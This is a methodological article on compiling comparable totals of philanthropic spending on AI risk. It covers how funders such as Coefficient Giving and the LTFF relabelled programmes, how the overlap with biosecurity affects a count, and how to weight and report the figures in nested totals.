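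Overlap work can also be left out of both totals. A researcher who estimated philanthropic spending on biosecurity in an online post found work on AI misuse hard to measure because much of it is counted as AI safety, which the estimate didn't cover. If the person compiling an AI total assumes that someone else is counting biological work, nobody counts it. The researcher guessed that work explicitly aimed at AI misuse in biology received between $1 million and $10 million a year, possibly a fair bit less, but did not think this included all the money going towards biological risk from AI, so the size of the gap is unknown.

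### Is all biosecurity spending part of AI risk?

The argument for counting all biosecurity spending as spending on AI risk, whatever the funder calls it, is that safeguards on AI models can fail. If someone gets round them, or uses a model that has none, then masks, clean air and early warning may prevent a global catastrophe. SecureBio argues that the world needs defences that don't depend on any one company's safeguards, and reports that leading models now outscore every human expert it has tested in that expert's own area. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity call also lists AI agents themselves, alongside terrorists and states, among those that might acquire biological weapons.

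AI makes biosecurity more useful, which is a good reason to spend more on it but a poor reason to count all of it as spending on AI risk. Arson makes a fire brigade more useful too, but the brigade's whole budget is not spending on arson. Natural pandemics, laboratory accidents and state weapons programmes were reasons to fund biosecurity before AI was a concern, and most of the work would still be worth doing if AI progress stopped.

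The grants support this reply, especially the older ones. Ten consecutive entries on Good Ventures' biosecurity list, from September 2023 to September 2024, total about $12.9 million. Nearly half of that, $6.3 million, went to three projects on antiviral drugs or related treatments: one on influenza, one on henipaviruses (a group of viruses that spread from animals to people) and one on interferon lambda, a protein that helps the body fight viruses. Another 40% was the grant to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which does belong partly under AI. Counting all ten grants at 100% would include influenza research in the total for AI spending.

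The claim also sets no clear limit on what to count. The researcher's online post put all philanthropic spending on biosecurity at roughly $1 billion a year, mostly for vaccines, disease surveillance and research into how pathogens cause disease. If AI makes every defence against pandemics count as work on AI risk, the total should include this money and the far larger sums that governments spend. The philanthropic money alone is nearly three times the $351 million that Coefficient Giving reported under its AI heading for 2025. The same reasoning would include most cybersecurity spending, because AI also makes hacking easier.

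Concern about AI probably accounts for a larger share of some funders' biosecurity money than it once did, and this weaker version of the claim is more convincing. The motive rule counts only that share. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants grew from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million in the first part of 2026, and it announced the increase together with its growth in AI grants. If it would have kept giving $30 million a year without any concern about AI, the motive rule would give its 2026 biosecurity grants a weight of about 80%.

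The true figure is probably lower, because the growth has other causes. Coefficient Giving is also expanding in anticipation of new donors, and its biosecurity team worries about dangers that don't require AI. One is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, which immune systems might fail to recognise. The team wants air filters and protective equipment partly to guard against them. Unless Coefficient Giving says how much it would have spent without concerns about AI, someone compiling a total can justify counting part of its recent spending on general defences, but not all of it.

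## Keeping totals comparable when funders rename or redraw their categories

Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants in 2024 and 2026 are comparable only if the biosecurity label covered the same kinds of work in both years. The labels for AI grants changed in late 2025, when Coefficient Giving renamed its AI programme in October and moved part of its field-building work into it in November. In 2026 two smaller funds announced that they were closing, and one has a successor with a different scope.

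A series break is a point where a change of definition makes later yearly figures incomparable with earlier ones. If a funder starts filing training courses under AI, its AI total rises that year even if its grants stay the same. Readers who see only the totals will probably mistake the difference for growth. But spending on AI risk was growing fast in 2025 and 2026, so they could just as easily dismiss real growth as relabelling.

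### A new name for the AI programme

On 15 October 2025, Coefficient Giving changed the name of its Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence programme to Navigating Transformative AI. According to its *AI Program Update* (2025), some people had taken the focus on risk to mean that the funder opposed AI development, or technological progress in general. The funder also wanted a shorter name that described what it supported instead of what it opposed.

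The new name did not by itself change where the money went. The funder said it was not leaving any area of grantmaking or changing how it chose grants, and that the "vast majority" of the work it paid for was still aimed at catastrophic risk. A compiler can therefore treat the old and new names as one label for 2025.

Totals for later years need more care because Coefficient Giving expects to broaden the programme over time. It thinks some of the best opportunities may lie in securing AI's largest benefits, though it says its thinking on this is still developing. A grant to speed up medical research with AI would fit the programme's new name but would not belong in a total for catastrophic risk.

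The funder pointed out that such work could also be described as reducing the risk that humanity misses the best outcomes. That description is too broad for a spending total, because a missed benefit is not a catastrophe. Counting missed benefits would include almost any project that uses AI to do good.

Coefficient Giving has not published the share that goes to AI's benefits, and "vast majority" could mean 85% or 99%. This uncertainty matters more as the programme grows. If grants under the label reached $1 billion in a year and 5% went to benefits, benefits would receive $50 million, more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to AI safety in 2025. It makes sense to read the largest new grants under the label each year and put any about benefits in a separate category with a weight of zero.

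### The split of the capacity-building programme

The November 2025 change affected totals more directly. Coefficient Giving divided the work of its Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building programme between the Navigating Transformative AI fund and the Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities fund. The team's members, structure and work stayed the same. A count of grants under the AI label could therefore rise solely because grants were reclassified.

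Relabeling a single grant can noticeably change a year's total. In May 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended $23.6 million over two years for MATS, and Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research — General Support* lists the grant under capacity building. If the funder moved it to the AI label, a total that counts grants in the year they were awarded would rise by $23.6 million for 2025, about twice what the LTFF gave to all causes in 2023 and 2024 combined.

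A compiler can't use the recipient's name to predict which grants will move, because the old labels did not separate training from research. In mid-2025 Open Philanthropy listed some training under its AI label, including $140,382 for AI safety bootcamps run by ML4Good. It also listed a grant for MATS's research expenses under that label, so MATS had grants under both labels before the split.

The split between the funds may also change. Outside donors can now give to one fund and not the other, and Coefficient Giving accepts that the resulting balance may differ from the one it would have chosen, so a ratio calculated for 2025 is a poor guide to 2027.

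One way to avoid the problem is to count both new funds together, since moving a grant from one to the other doesn't change the sum. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* did this for its figure of roughly $400 million. However, that figure also includes work on catastrophic risks in general and support for the effective altruism movement.

This break probably doesn't affect Coefficient Giving's own headline figures either. Both its 2024 and 2025 figures include field-building, so moving field-building to the AI fund should not have caused the doubling between them, unless the funder used different definitions for the two years.

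### Whether the funder relabelled old grants

In today's grant list, at least some grants under the AI label from before the changes no longer carry their original labels. Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Safety Seminar*, a third-party copy of a grant record, shows a $6,500 grant under Navigating Transformative AI. The funder's description of the grant still places it under potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence, so the label is newer than the description.

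The fund's grant counter supports the same conclusion. Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI* page showed more than 570 grants on 18 November 2025, about a month after the renaming, so most of those grants must predate the new name.

The evidence on old capacity-building grants is mixed. Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS 4.0* shows a June 2023 grant of about $1.24 million under the AI label, but its description places it in the focus area for building the community of people who work on catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving may have moved the grant after the split, or the grant may have had an AI label from the start, as MATS's research expenses did in 2025. The $23.6 million MATS grant still has the capacity-building label on the wiki, but the wiki marks that entry as having failed a check against its source, so the label may be out of date.

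The funds' overall figures don't settle the question. Coefficient Giving credits the Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities fund with nearly as much money as the old capacity-building page showed, so the new fund may have inherited most of the old programme's history. But the new fund's page counts only about a fifth as many grants. Perhaps the new count leaves out small grants to individuals, or the new total includes large grants from other programmes.

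A partly relabelled database is the hardest for a compiler to use. If old grants keep their old labels, the break in the series falls on a known date and is easy to mark. If the funder relabels every grant, the current list gives a consistent series, although it no longer matches totals published earlier. If the funder relabels only some grants, the list has neither a single break date nor a consistent series, so the compiler has to check grants individually.

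### Two small funds that are closing

The LTFF, a mixed fund, closed in August 2026 and was replaced by one that works on AI. In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, its lead explains that many other grantmakers now support the same kinds of AI safety project, and that the managers had other work that seemed more valuable. He also found that unusual grants, such as those to individuals or for-profit companies, often created legal risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which houses EA Funds.

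Its replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, excludes biosecurity and nuclear work except where it overlaps with AI. The fund also accepts projects on "flourishing futures" (how to make a future with advanced AI go very well) and digital sentience (whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally). EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page says such projects will probably be a minority of its grants because the fund expects few applications for them.

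Nearly all of the new fund's money will therefore concern AI, but slightly less will concern catastrophic AI risk. Applying the LTFF's 2024 AI share of 74% to the new fund would undercount its spending on that risk, and applying 100% would slightly overcount it. If each fund gave away $5 million in a year, and 95% of the new fund's money went to work on catastrophic AI risk, the amount counted by content would be $3.7 million for the LTFF and $4.75 million for the new fund.

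This increase would be real, unlike the one from the capacity-building split, because money that used to go to other causes would now go to work on AI. A compiler who had always counted the LTFF in full would record $5 million in both years and miss the increase.

Grants like those the LTFF used to make can also come from outside the Transformative AI Fund. EA Funds planned to put about a quarter of the LTFF's remaining balance, roughly $0.9 million, into the new fund. The other $2.8 million was for existing applicants and longtermist projects, mostly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, a platform on which several funders assess the same applications. Some LTFF managers will also keep making grants through the AI Risk Mitigation Fund. Someone who compares the LTFF's $5.4 million in 2024 with the new fund's first grants alone could conclude that support for small projects had collapsed.

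A compiler should count the $0.9 million only when it reaches the final recipients, as with other transfers between funders. The same applies to the $2.8 million if both the LTFF and Lightcone Commons publish the grants it funds.

The new fund plans to publish breakdowns by cause, which should make its AI share easier to check. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the first quarterly report is due before the end of 2026. EA Funds does not appear to have published it by early October, so any weight for the fund is still a forecast based on its stated scope.

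Longview Philanthropy is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund because it found that a public fund covering several causes needed sustained attention, and it thinks it is better suited to advising major donors. The fund had more than 2,000 donors. The fund will make one last round of grants, and a final report is planned for later in 2026, which should help anyone compiling totals close the fund's data series.

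Both closures affected Giving What We Can, whose Risks and Resilience Fund had passed its money to these two funds. Giving What We Can's *Transformative AI Fund* page describes the new fund as a successor to the LTFF with a similar remit. However, Giving What We Can will not rely on its LTFF evaluation to recommend the new fund, because the team and scope have changed and it wants to see a track record first. This is sensible for judging a fund's quality, which depends on who makes the decisions. The change of team hardly matters for a spending series, and a compiler can link the two funds as long as they account for the change of scope.

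Donations to the Risks and Resilience Fund that arrived before October 2026 still go to the two closing funds. Giving What We Can may send some of the money that arrives later to Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund, the only one of eight potential evaluators it approached that was ready for assessment in 2026. It will hold the rest until it finishes more evaluations in early 2027. AI spending from this source could therefore fall to nothing for several months and then recover, without any change in what donors want.

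### Recounting one year under both sets of labels

To measure a break, a compiler needs the grant list as it stood before the labels changed. The safest approach is to save a copy of the whole list every time a total is published, with the date in the file name. Saving the grant descriptions also helps, because they often include the original focus area, as the Stanford one does.

Copies saved by other people can fill gaps. DataHub's *Open Philanthropy Grants* holds a version of the database with columns for the grant, recipient, focus area, amount and date. The dates are for the grants, so the compiler still has to find out when someone saved the copy. It can't be older than the newest grant in the file.

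The next step is a conversion table that records what happened to each label:

| Old label or fund | Where the work went | Date of change | How to treat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential Risks from Advanced AI | Navigating Transformative AI | October 2025 | Join the two, but list work on AI's benefits separately |
| Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building | Navigating Transformative AI or Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities | November 2025 | Assign each grant individually |
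| Forecasting | Other Coefficient Giving funds, including Navigating Transformative AI | March 2026 | Assign each grant individually |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Transformative AI Fund, Lightcone Commons and others | August 2026 | Estimate the AI share of each fund and remove transfers |
| Emerging Challenges Fund | No direct successor | Late 2026 | End the series after the final grants |

When a funder splits a label, the table needs a second sheet with one row per grant. For example, in July 2025 Open Philanthropy used the label "capacity building" for a $200,000 grant for an AI safety conference run by Epistea. The grant's row should give that old label, the current label, and the compiler's own judgement that the conference is about AI, which stays useful if the funder changes its labels again.

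The compiler then totals one year's grants twice, once under the old labels and once under the new ones. For Coefficient Giving, 2025 is the natural choice because the changes came late that year. Both totals must cover the same grants, so the compiler should leave out any that are missing from the older copy of the list, or assign them an old label by hand.

Suppose a funder gives $100 million under its AI label and $60 million for field-building in the same year. It then moves half of the field-building money to the AI label.

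| Same year, same grants | Old labels ($ million) | New labels ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| AI label | 100 | 130 |
| Field-building under another label | 60 | 30 |
| Total | 160 | 160 |

The AI label has grown by 30%, from $100 million to $130 million, although the funder has not spent an extra dollar. If the label reaches $156 million the following year, the right comparison is with $130 million, which gives growth of 20%. Comparing it with the originally published $100 million would give 56%.

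The compiler should publish both figures for the overlapping year. The $100 million figure is comparable with earlier years, and the $130 million figure with later ones. On a chart, one line should end and another begin in that year, so that readers can see that the $30 million difference comes from the change in categories.

Multiplying all earlier figures by 1.3 would correctly turn the two lines into one only if field-building was always the same size relative to the AI label. Suppose that a few years earlier the funder gave $80 million under the AI label and $20 million for field-building, half of it about AI. Under the new labels, that year's total would have been $90 million, but multiplying by 1.3 gives $104 million. Coefficient Giving's capacity-building grants grew several times over between 2019 and 2025, so a single multiplier could be quite inaccurate for the early years. Recounting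 those years from the grant list is much safer, though slower.

If a total uses weights, the compiler also has to update them when a category is split. Before the split, a compiler might have counted the $60 million of field-building at 50%, for a total of $130 million. If the funder moved exactly the half that was about AI, the remaining $30 million should have a weight of zero, and the total stays at $130 million. A compiler who keeps the old weight of 50% would add another $15 million and report $145 million. In practice the division will not be that exact, so the compiler should read a sample of the remaining grants and set a new weight.

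When no old copy exists, grant descriptions and earlier published totals may allow a rough recount. If they don't, the compiler can report the years before and after the change as two separate series and leave out the growth rate between them.

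## One funder's totals under several boundaries, and how to report them

Even when no labels change, one funder can have several correct totals for the same year. Coefficient Giving has published two for 2024, $46 million and $168 million, and outsiders have produced others.

### Coefficient Giving's totals from 2024 to 2026

The $46 million covers only technical AI safety. It comes from the chief executive's letter of March 2026, in which Coefficient Giving also reports $157 million for the same work in 2025, across more than 200 grants. The $168 million comes from the funder's post of September 2026 and covers technical AI safety, security and field-building. For 2025, Coefficient Giving reports $351 million for those three kinds of work. It counts biosecurity separately, at $30 million in 2024 and $65 million in 2025.

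Outsiders who worked from grant records arrived at totals below $168 million for 2024. McAleese counted $63.6 million in AI safety grants. Another analysis, cited by Longterm Wiki, found $28 million in technical grants, 68% of it for evaluations and benchmarks, which test what AI models can do.

| What the total covers | 2024 ($ million) | 2025 ($ million) | 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded technical grants, outside count | 28 | – | – |
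| Technical AI safety, funder's figure | 46 | 157 | Not published |
| AI safety grants, McAleese | 63.6 | – | – |
| Technical safety, security and field-building | 168 | 351 | Over 1,000 expected |
| The same three plus all biosecurity | 198 | 416 | Over 1,150 expected |

The last row is a useful outer limit, but it is too broad for a total of AI-risk spending because it includes general pandemic defences. Its 2026 figure combines a full-year AI forecast with the $150 million that Coefficient Giving had given to biosecurity by September, so the final total should be higher if the AI forecast holds.

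That forecast is somewhat uncertain. In March the chief executive warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because staff might spend their time building new organisations that could use more money later. By September the funder expected to pass $1 billion, and in August alone it had committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. A chart should mark the 2026 figure as a forecast until the year's results are published.

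Open Philanthropy's $46 million for technical safety in 2024 is also easy to confuse with McAleese's older estimate that the funder spent $46 million on AI safety in 2023, which covers more than technical research. Anyone who compared the two would conclude that giving had not grown, but McAleese's own figures for the two years show a rise of 38%.

The figure chosen for this one funder can change both the field's total and the funder's share of it. McAleese's 2024 estimate for all the funders he covers is $111.2 million, less than Coefficient Giving later reported for itself. Coefficient Giving accounts for $63.6 million of McAleese's total, or 57%. Replacing that figure with $168 million would raise its share to 78%, and replacing it with $46 million would lower it to 49%. These shares are reliable only if the compiler uses the same boundary for every funder.

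### Growth from 2024 to 2025

The total for technical safety, security and field-building was 3.7 times the total for technical safety alone in 2024, and 2.2 times in 2025. The ratio fell because technical safety grants grew faster than the rest, so the growth rate depends on which total the compiler uses.

| 2024 figure ($ million) | 2025 figure ($ million) | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|
| 46 (technical) | 157 (technical) | 3.4-fold rise |
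| 168 (with security and field-building) | 351 (with security and field-building) | 2.1-fold rise |
| 198 (with biosecurity) | 416 (with biosecurity) | 2.1-fold rise |
| 46 (technical) | 351 (with security and field-building) | 7.6-fold rise |
| 168 (with security and field-building) | 157 (technical) | 7% fall |

The first three comparisons are valid, but the last two are not. The invalid ones are easy to make by mistake because the figures come from two documents about AI safety work that the same funder published six months apart. Someone who took the 2024 figure from the letter and the 2025 figure from the post would report a 7.6-fold rise, more than twice the growth in either consistent series.

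The 3.4-fold rise in technical grants and the 2.1-fold rise in the larger totals are both real. If the larger totals contain all the technical grants, technical safety made up 27% of the money in 2024 and 45% in 2025, and accounted for $111 million of the $183 million increase. On that assumption, the rest grew by 59%, from $122 million to $194 million. The chief executive credits much of the technical growth to a call for proposals the team released in early 2025, with a faster approval process.

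The 3.4-fold rise is the better figure for studying the supply of research money. The 2.1-fold rise is better for describing the funder's overall effort, and it is also less affected by changes in how staff divide grants between research and training.

### Does the $168 million include AI governance?

Taken literally, Coefficient Giving's description of the $168 million leaves out governance, meaning work on the laws, policies and international agreements that apply to AI. The omission matters because the funder runs a separate call for governance proposals, which covers policy, law, international coordination and strategic analysis, among other work. Grants under that call are typically $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years.

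Some evidence supports a broader reading. The September post also mentions the funder's AI policy work and gives Epoch, whose data and economics programmes are not technical safety research in the usual sense, as an example of a growing grantee. The post may use "security" or "fieldbuilding" loosely enough to cover such grants.

Subtracting the $157 million for technical safety and the $150 million that Bergal's capacity-building team gave from the 2025 figure leaves about $44 million. That would cover a moderate-sized governance programme, but security grants could also account for all of it, so subtraction does not settle the question either. The remainder is also uncertain, because the team gave somewhat more than $150 million and some of its grants may fall outside the total.

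Comparing the funder's total with outside figures doesn't help much either. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* total for 2025, roughly $400 million, includes public governance grants and is about $49 million higher than the funder's $351 million. But the bulletin also counted grants for catastrophic risks in general and missed private grants, so the difference doesn't measure the size of the governance programme.

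The published record therefore doesn't establish whether the $168 million includes governance grants, although the wording suggests it doesn't. A compiler should quote the funder's description in full and state that this is unclear. If the grants are excluded, even $168 million understates what Coefficient Giving spent on AI risk in 2024, and the compiler needs to add them. If they are already included, adding them would count them twice. Emailing the funder is probably the only way to find out.

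### Other reasons the totals differ

Much of the $122 million gap between the two 2024 figures is probably spending on field-building and security that the narrow total's label excludes. But categories may not explain the whole gap, because totals can also differ for other reasons, and the funder has not published the list of grants behind either figure.

Missing grants are the most likely reason that outside counts are low. For 2025, the bulletin found 226 public grants in two funds that together cover technical safety, governance, capacity building and general catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving reports more than 200 grants for technical safety alone. If all of those were on the public list, at most 25 other grants would have to account for the remaining $243 million, at nearly $10 million each. That is hard to believe, because grants from the old capacity-building programme averaged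 about $350,000. Unless Coefficient Giving's count covers more than one year, the list probably omits many small grants or combines them.

Public records also change after the award. Open Philanthropy dated its grant for the ARENA training course January 2025, but it updated the amount in May, according to the grant text copied by Longterm Wiki. The $28 million count of technical grants for 2024 may be lower than the funder's $46 million partly because some entries arrived late, though the two figures may also use different definitions of technical work. Late entries and private grants are weaker explanations for the gap between the funder's own two figures, since its staff can see every grant.

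How multi-year grants are counted could affect any of the figures. In September 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended $28.7 million over three years for FAR.AI, partly to expand its technical research team, according to a grant record on Longterm Wiki (2026). Counting the whole grant in 2025 adds $28.7 million to that year's total, while spreading it evenly adds about $9.6 million a year.

The difference between commitments and spending will matter more for 2026. Coefficient Giving made most of its grants above $20 million for global catastrophic risks this year, and it recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab. A total based on commitments will therefore rise faster than grantees' spending, and it could fall in 2027 while grantees are still spending the money.

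"Committed" can also describe money budgeted for grants not yet chosen. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, reports that Coefficient Giving made this kind of commitment for 2026, of $1 billion to charities recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates global health programmes. By 30 November, Coefficient Giving had funded 30 grants to such charities, worth about $373.4 million. The AI figures look more like approved grants, because the September post describes particular awards, but the funder doesn't define "committed" there. The letter's figure for technical safety is for "giving", while the post's is for money "committed", so the two may not have the same basis.

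Coefficient Giving also directs money from donors other than Good Ventures, but it hasn't published how much of that money goes to AI. The AI total may include some of it that doesn't appear on the public grant list. If so, anyone who adds those donors' own reports to Coefficient Giving's figure would count that money twice.

The funder also makes investments, which can return money. The headline of the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) describes a promise of future equity to the foundation, which pays for mosquito nets. If a compiler counted such an investment as AI spending and the later proceeds as malaria spending, the same money would appear under two causes. There is no public information on whether the AI totals include any investments, so a careful compiler would also ask about this.

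The 3.7-fold ratio for 2024 is therefore a fair measure of how far two published totals differ, but reports should not present it as an exact measure of how much AI spending labels hide.

### Reporting a total in nested lines

Anyone compiling these figures can avoid many of these problems by publishing several cumulative totals. The first covers only technical research. Later totals add governance, then field-building, then forecasting and general existential-risk research, and finally the overlap between AI and biosecurity. Readers can use the total that fits their question.

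Each line needs an amount, a weight and a running total. The table below does this for Coefficient Giving in 2025, using the content rule. It assumes that the $351 million includes everything from the technical and capacity-building teams, and puts the remaining $44 million under governance and security. The weights are illustrative, although 85% for field-building is close to the share in the small sample of grants discussed earlier.

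| Line | Amount ($ million) | Weight | Counted ($ million) | Running total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 157 | 100% | 157.0 | 157.0 |
| Plus governance and security | 44 | 100% | 44.0 | 201.0 |
| Plus field-building | 150 | 85% | 127.5 | 328.5 |
| Plus forecasting and general research | 15.9 | 50% | 8.0 | 336.5 |
| Plus AI-biosecurity overlap | 65 | 10% | 6.5 | 343.0 |

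The amounts for the last two lines are imperfect. The $15.9 million covers only the former forecasting fund, because there is no separate figure for general research. The $65 million is all of the funder's biosecurity spending, and the 10% weight stands in for the part that concerns AI. A compiler with access to the grants should replace both with actual sums.

The final total of $343 million covers more categories than the funder's $351 million but is lower, because it leaves out 15% of field-building ($22.5 million) and adds only $14.5 million for forecasting and biosecurity. Readers who saw only the two totals might wrongly assume that the $343 million covered fewer categories.

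The field-building weight matters most, because changing it by ten percentage points changes the total by $15 million, compared with $6.5 million for biosecurity and $1.6 million for forecasting. Some weights are also less certain than others, so it helps to calculate how the total changes across a reasonable range for each.

| Category | Reasonable weights by content | Effect on the total ($ million) |
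|---|---|---|
| Field-building | 50–100% | 75.0 |
| AI-biosecurity overlap | 0–30% | 19.5 |
| Forecasting and general research | 0–100% | 15.9 |

The total is $276 million with every doubtful weight at its lowest and about $386 million with every one at its highest. Reading the largest field-building grants would narrow this range more than any work on forecasting would. The range covers only uncertainty about the weights. If the $351 million turns out to exclude governance grants, adding them would raise both ends.

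Which spending lines affect the total most can change from year to year and with the counting rule. For 2026, changing the counted share of Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants by ten percentage points already moves the total by at least $15 million, as much as the same change for field-building in 2025. The motive rule could give recent biosecurity spending a much higher weight, which could easily make biosecurity the most important line. A compiler should recalculate these effects each year.

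Nesting also makes the wider totals less sensitive to how a compiler sorts mixed grants. The FAR.AI grant is titled "AI Safety Research and Field-building", and counting all of it as research could noticeably change the first line. The choice affects the third line much less, because that running total includes both research and field-building. It would not affect the third line at all if research and field-building had equal weights.

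When there is room for only one figure, the compiler can still add the main choices in a few sentences. For the example above, the text might read:

Coefficient Giving committed about $343 million to reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2025, when grants are counted by what the work is about. Weighting the grants in other reasonable ways gives $276–386 million, and technical research alone comes to $157 million. The total counts commitments rather than payments and may leave out some governance grants.

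### Checking someone else's total

Many published totals come with less explanation than that. Five questions are usually enough to decide what such a figure can support:

1. **Rule:** Did the compiler count grants by label, content or motive, and does that suit the question?
2. **Labels:** Which funds and programmes are in the total, and which are missing?
3. **Weights:** What share of each category counts? If the compiler gives no weights, each included category probably counts in full.
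4. **Year and basis:** Which year does the figure cover, and does it measure commitments, grants on a public list or money paid out?
5. **Overlaps:** Could the same money appear twice, through transfers between funders or through two causes?

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* explains most of its sources, which makes its estimate a good one to test. Its stated rule is to count only the AI safety grantmaking of funders with several causes, which is close to a content rule. But its figure of roughly $400 million for Coefficient Giving is the sum of public grants from two whole funds, which follows a label rule.

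The bulletin names both funds in a footnote, which is more than many estimates do, but it gives no weights and doesn't show how much of the $400 million came from each fund. If a quarter of the money came from Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities and half of that quarter was about AI, the total by content would be $350 million. The bulletin doesn't include enough information to tell whether those proportions are realistic.

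The Survival and Flourishing Fund's row has the same problem. The bulletin's $35 million is essentially the fund's whole 2025 round, including biosecurity, while the best available estimate of the AI part is $29.4 million.

The Coefficient Giving figure covers public grants for 2025, but other rows are calculated differently. The bulletin's figure for AISTOF, a fund for urgent needs in AI safety, appears to be the $30 million raised over three years divided by three, because the fund has not reported how much it has given away. For Longview Philanthropy, the bulletin uses the money Longview directed in 2025 and estimates $350 million for 2026 by doubling the increase in the first half of the year. These are reasonable ways to fill gaps, but they make the rows less comparable than they look.

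According to the bulletin, some money may appear in more than one row, such as Coefficient Giving's grants to BlueDot, which now makes its own grants. The bulletin's compiler doesn't expect this to change the overall picture much, which seems right for 2025, when BlueDot made no grants. The rows for that year add up to about $550 million, more than 70% of it from Coefficient Giving. Replacing the bulletin's $400 million for Coefficient Giving with the funder's own figure of $351 million would lower the total by $49 million, which is more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund's entire contribution.

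The bulletin's figure is therefore a sound rough measure of what Coefficient Giving publicly granted under two labels in 2025. It is too broad to measure research funding. It is also a poor basis for calculating growth, because comparing it with the funder's $168 million for 2024 would show a 2.4-fold rise, whereas using the September post for both years gives a 2.1-fold rise.
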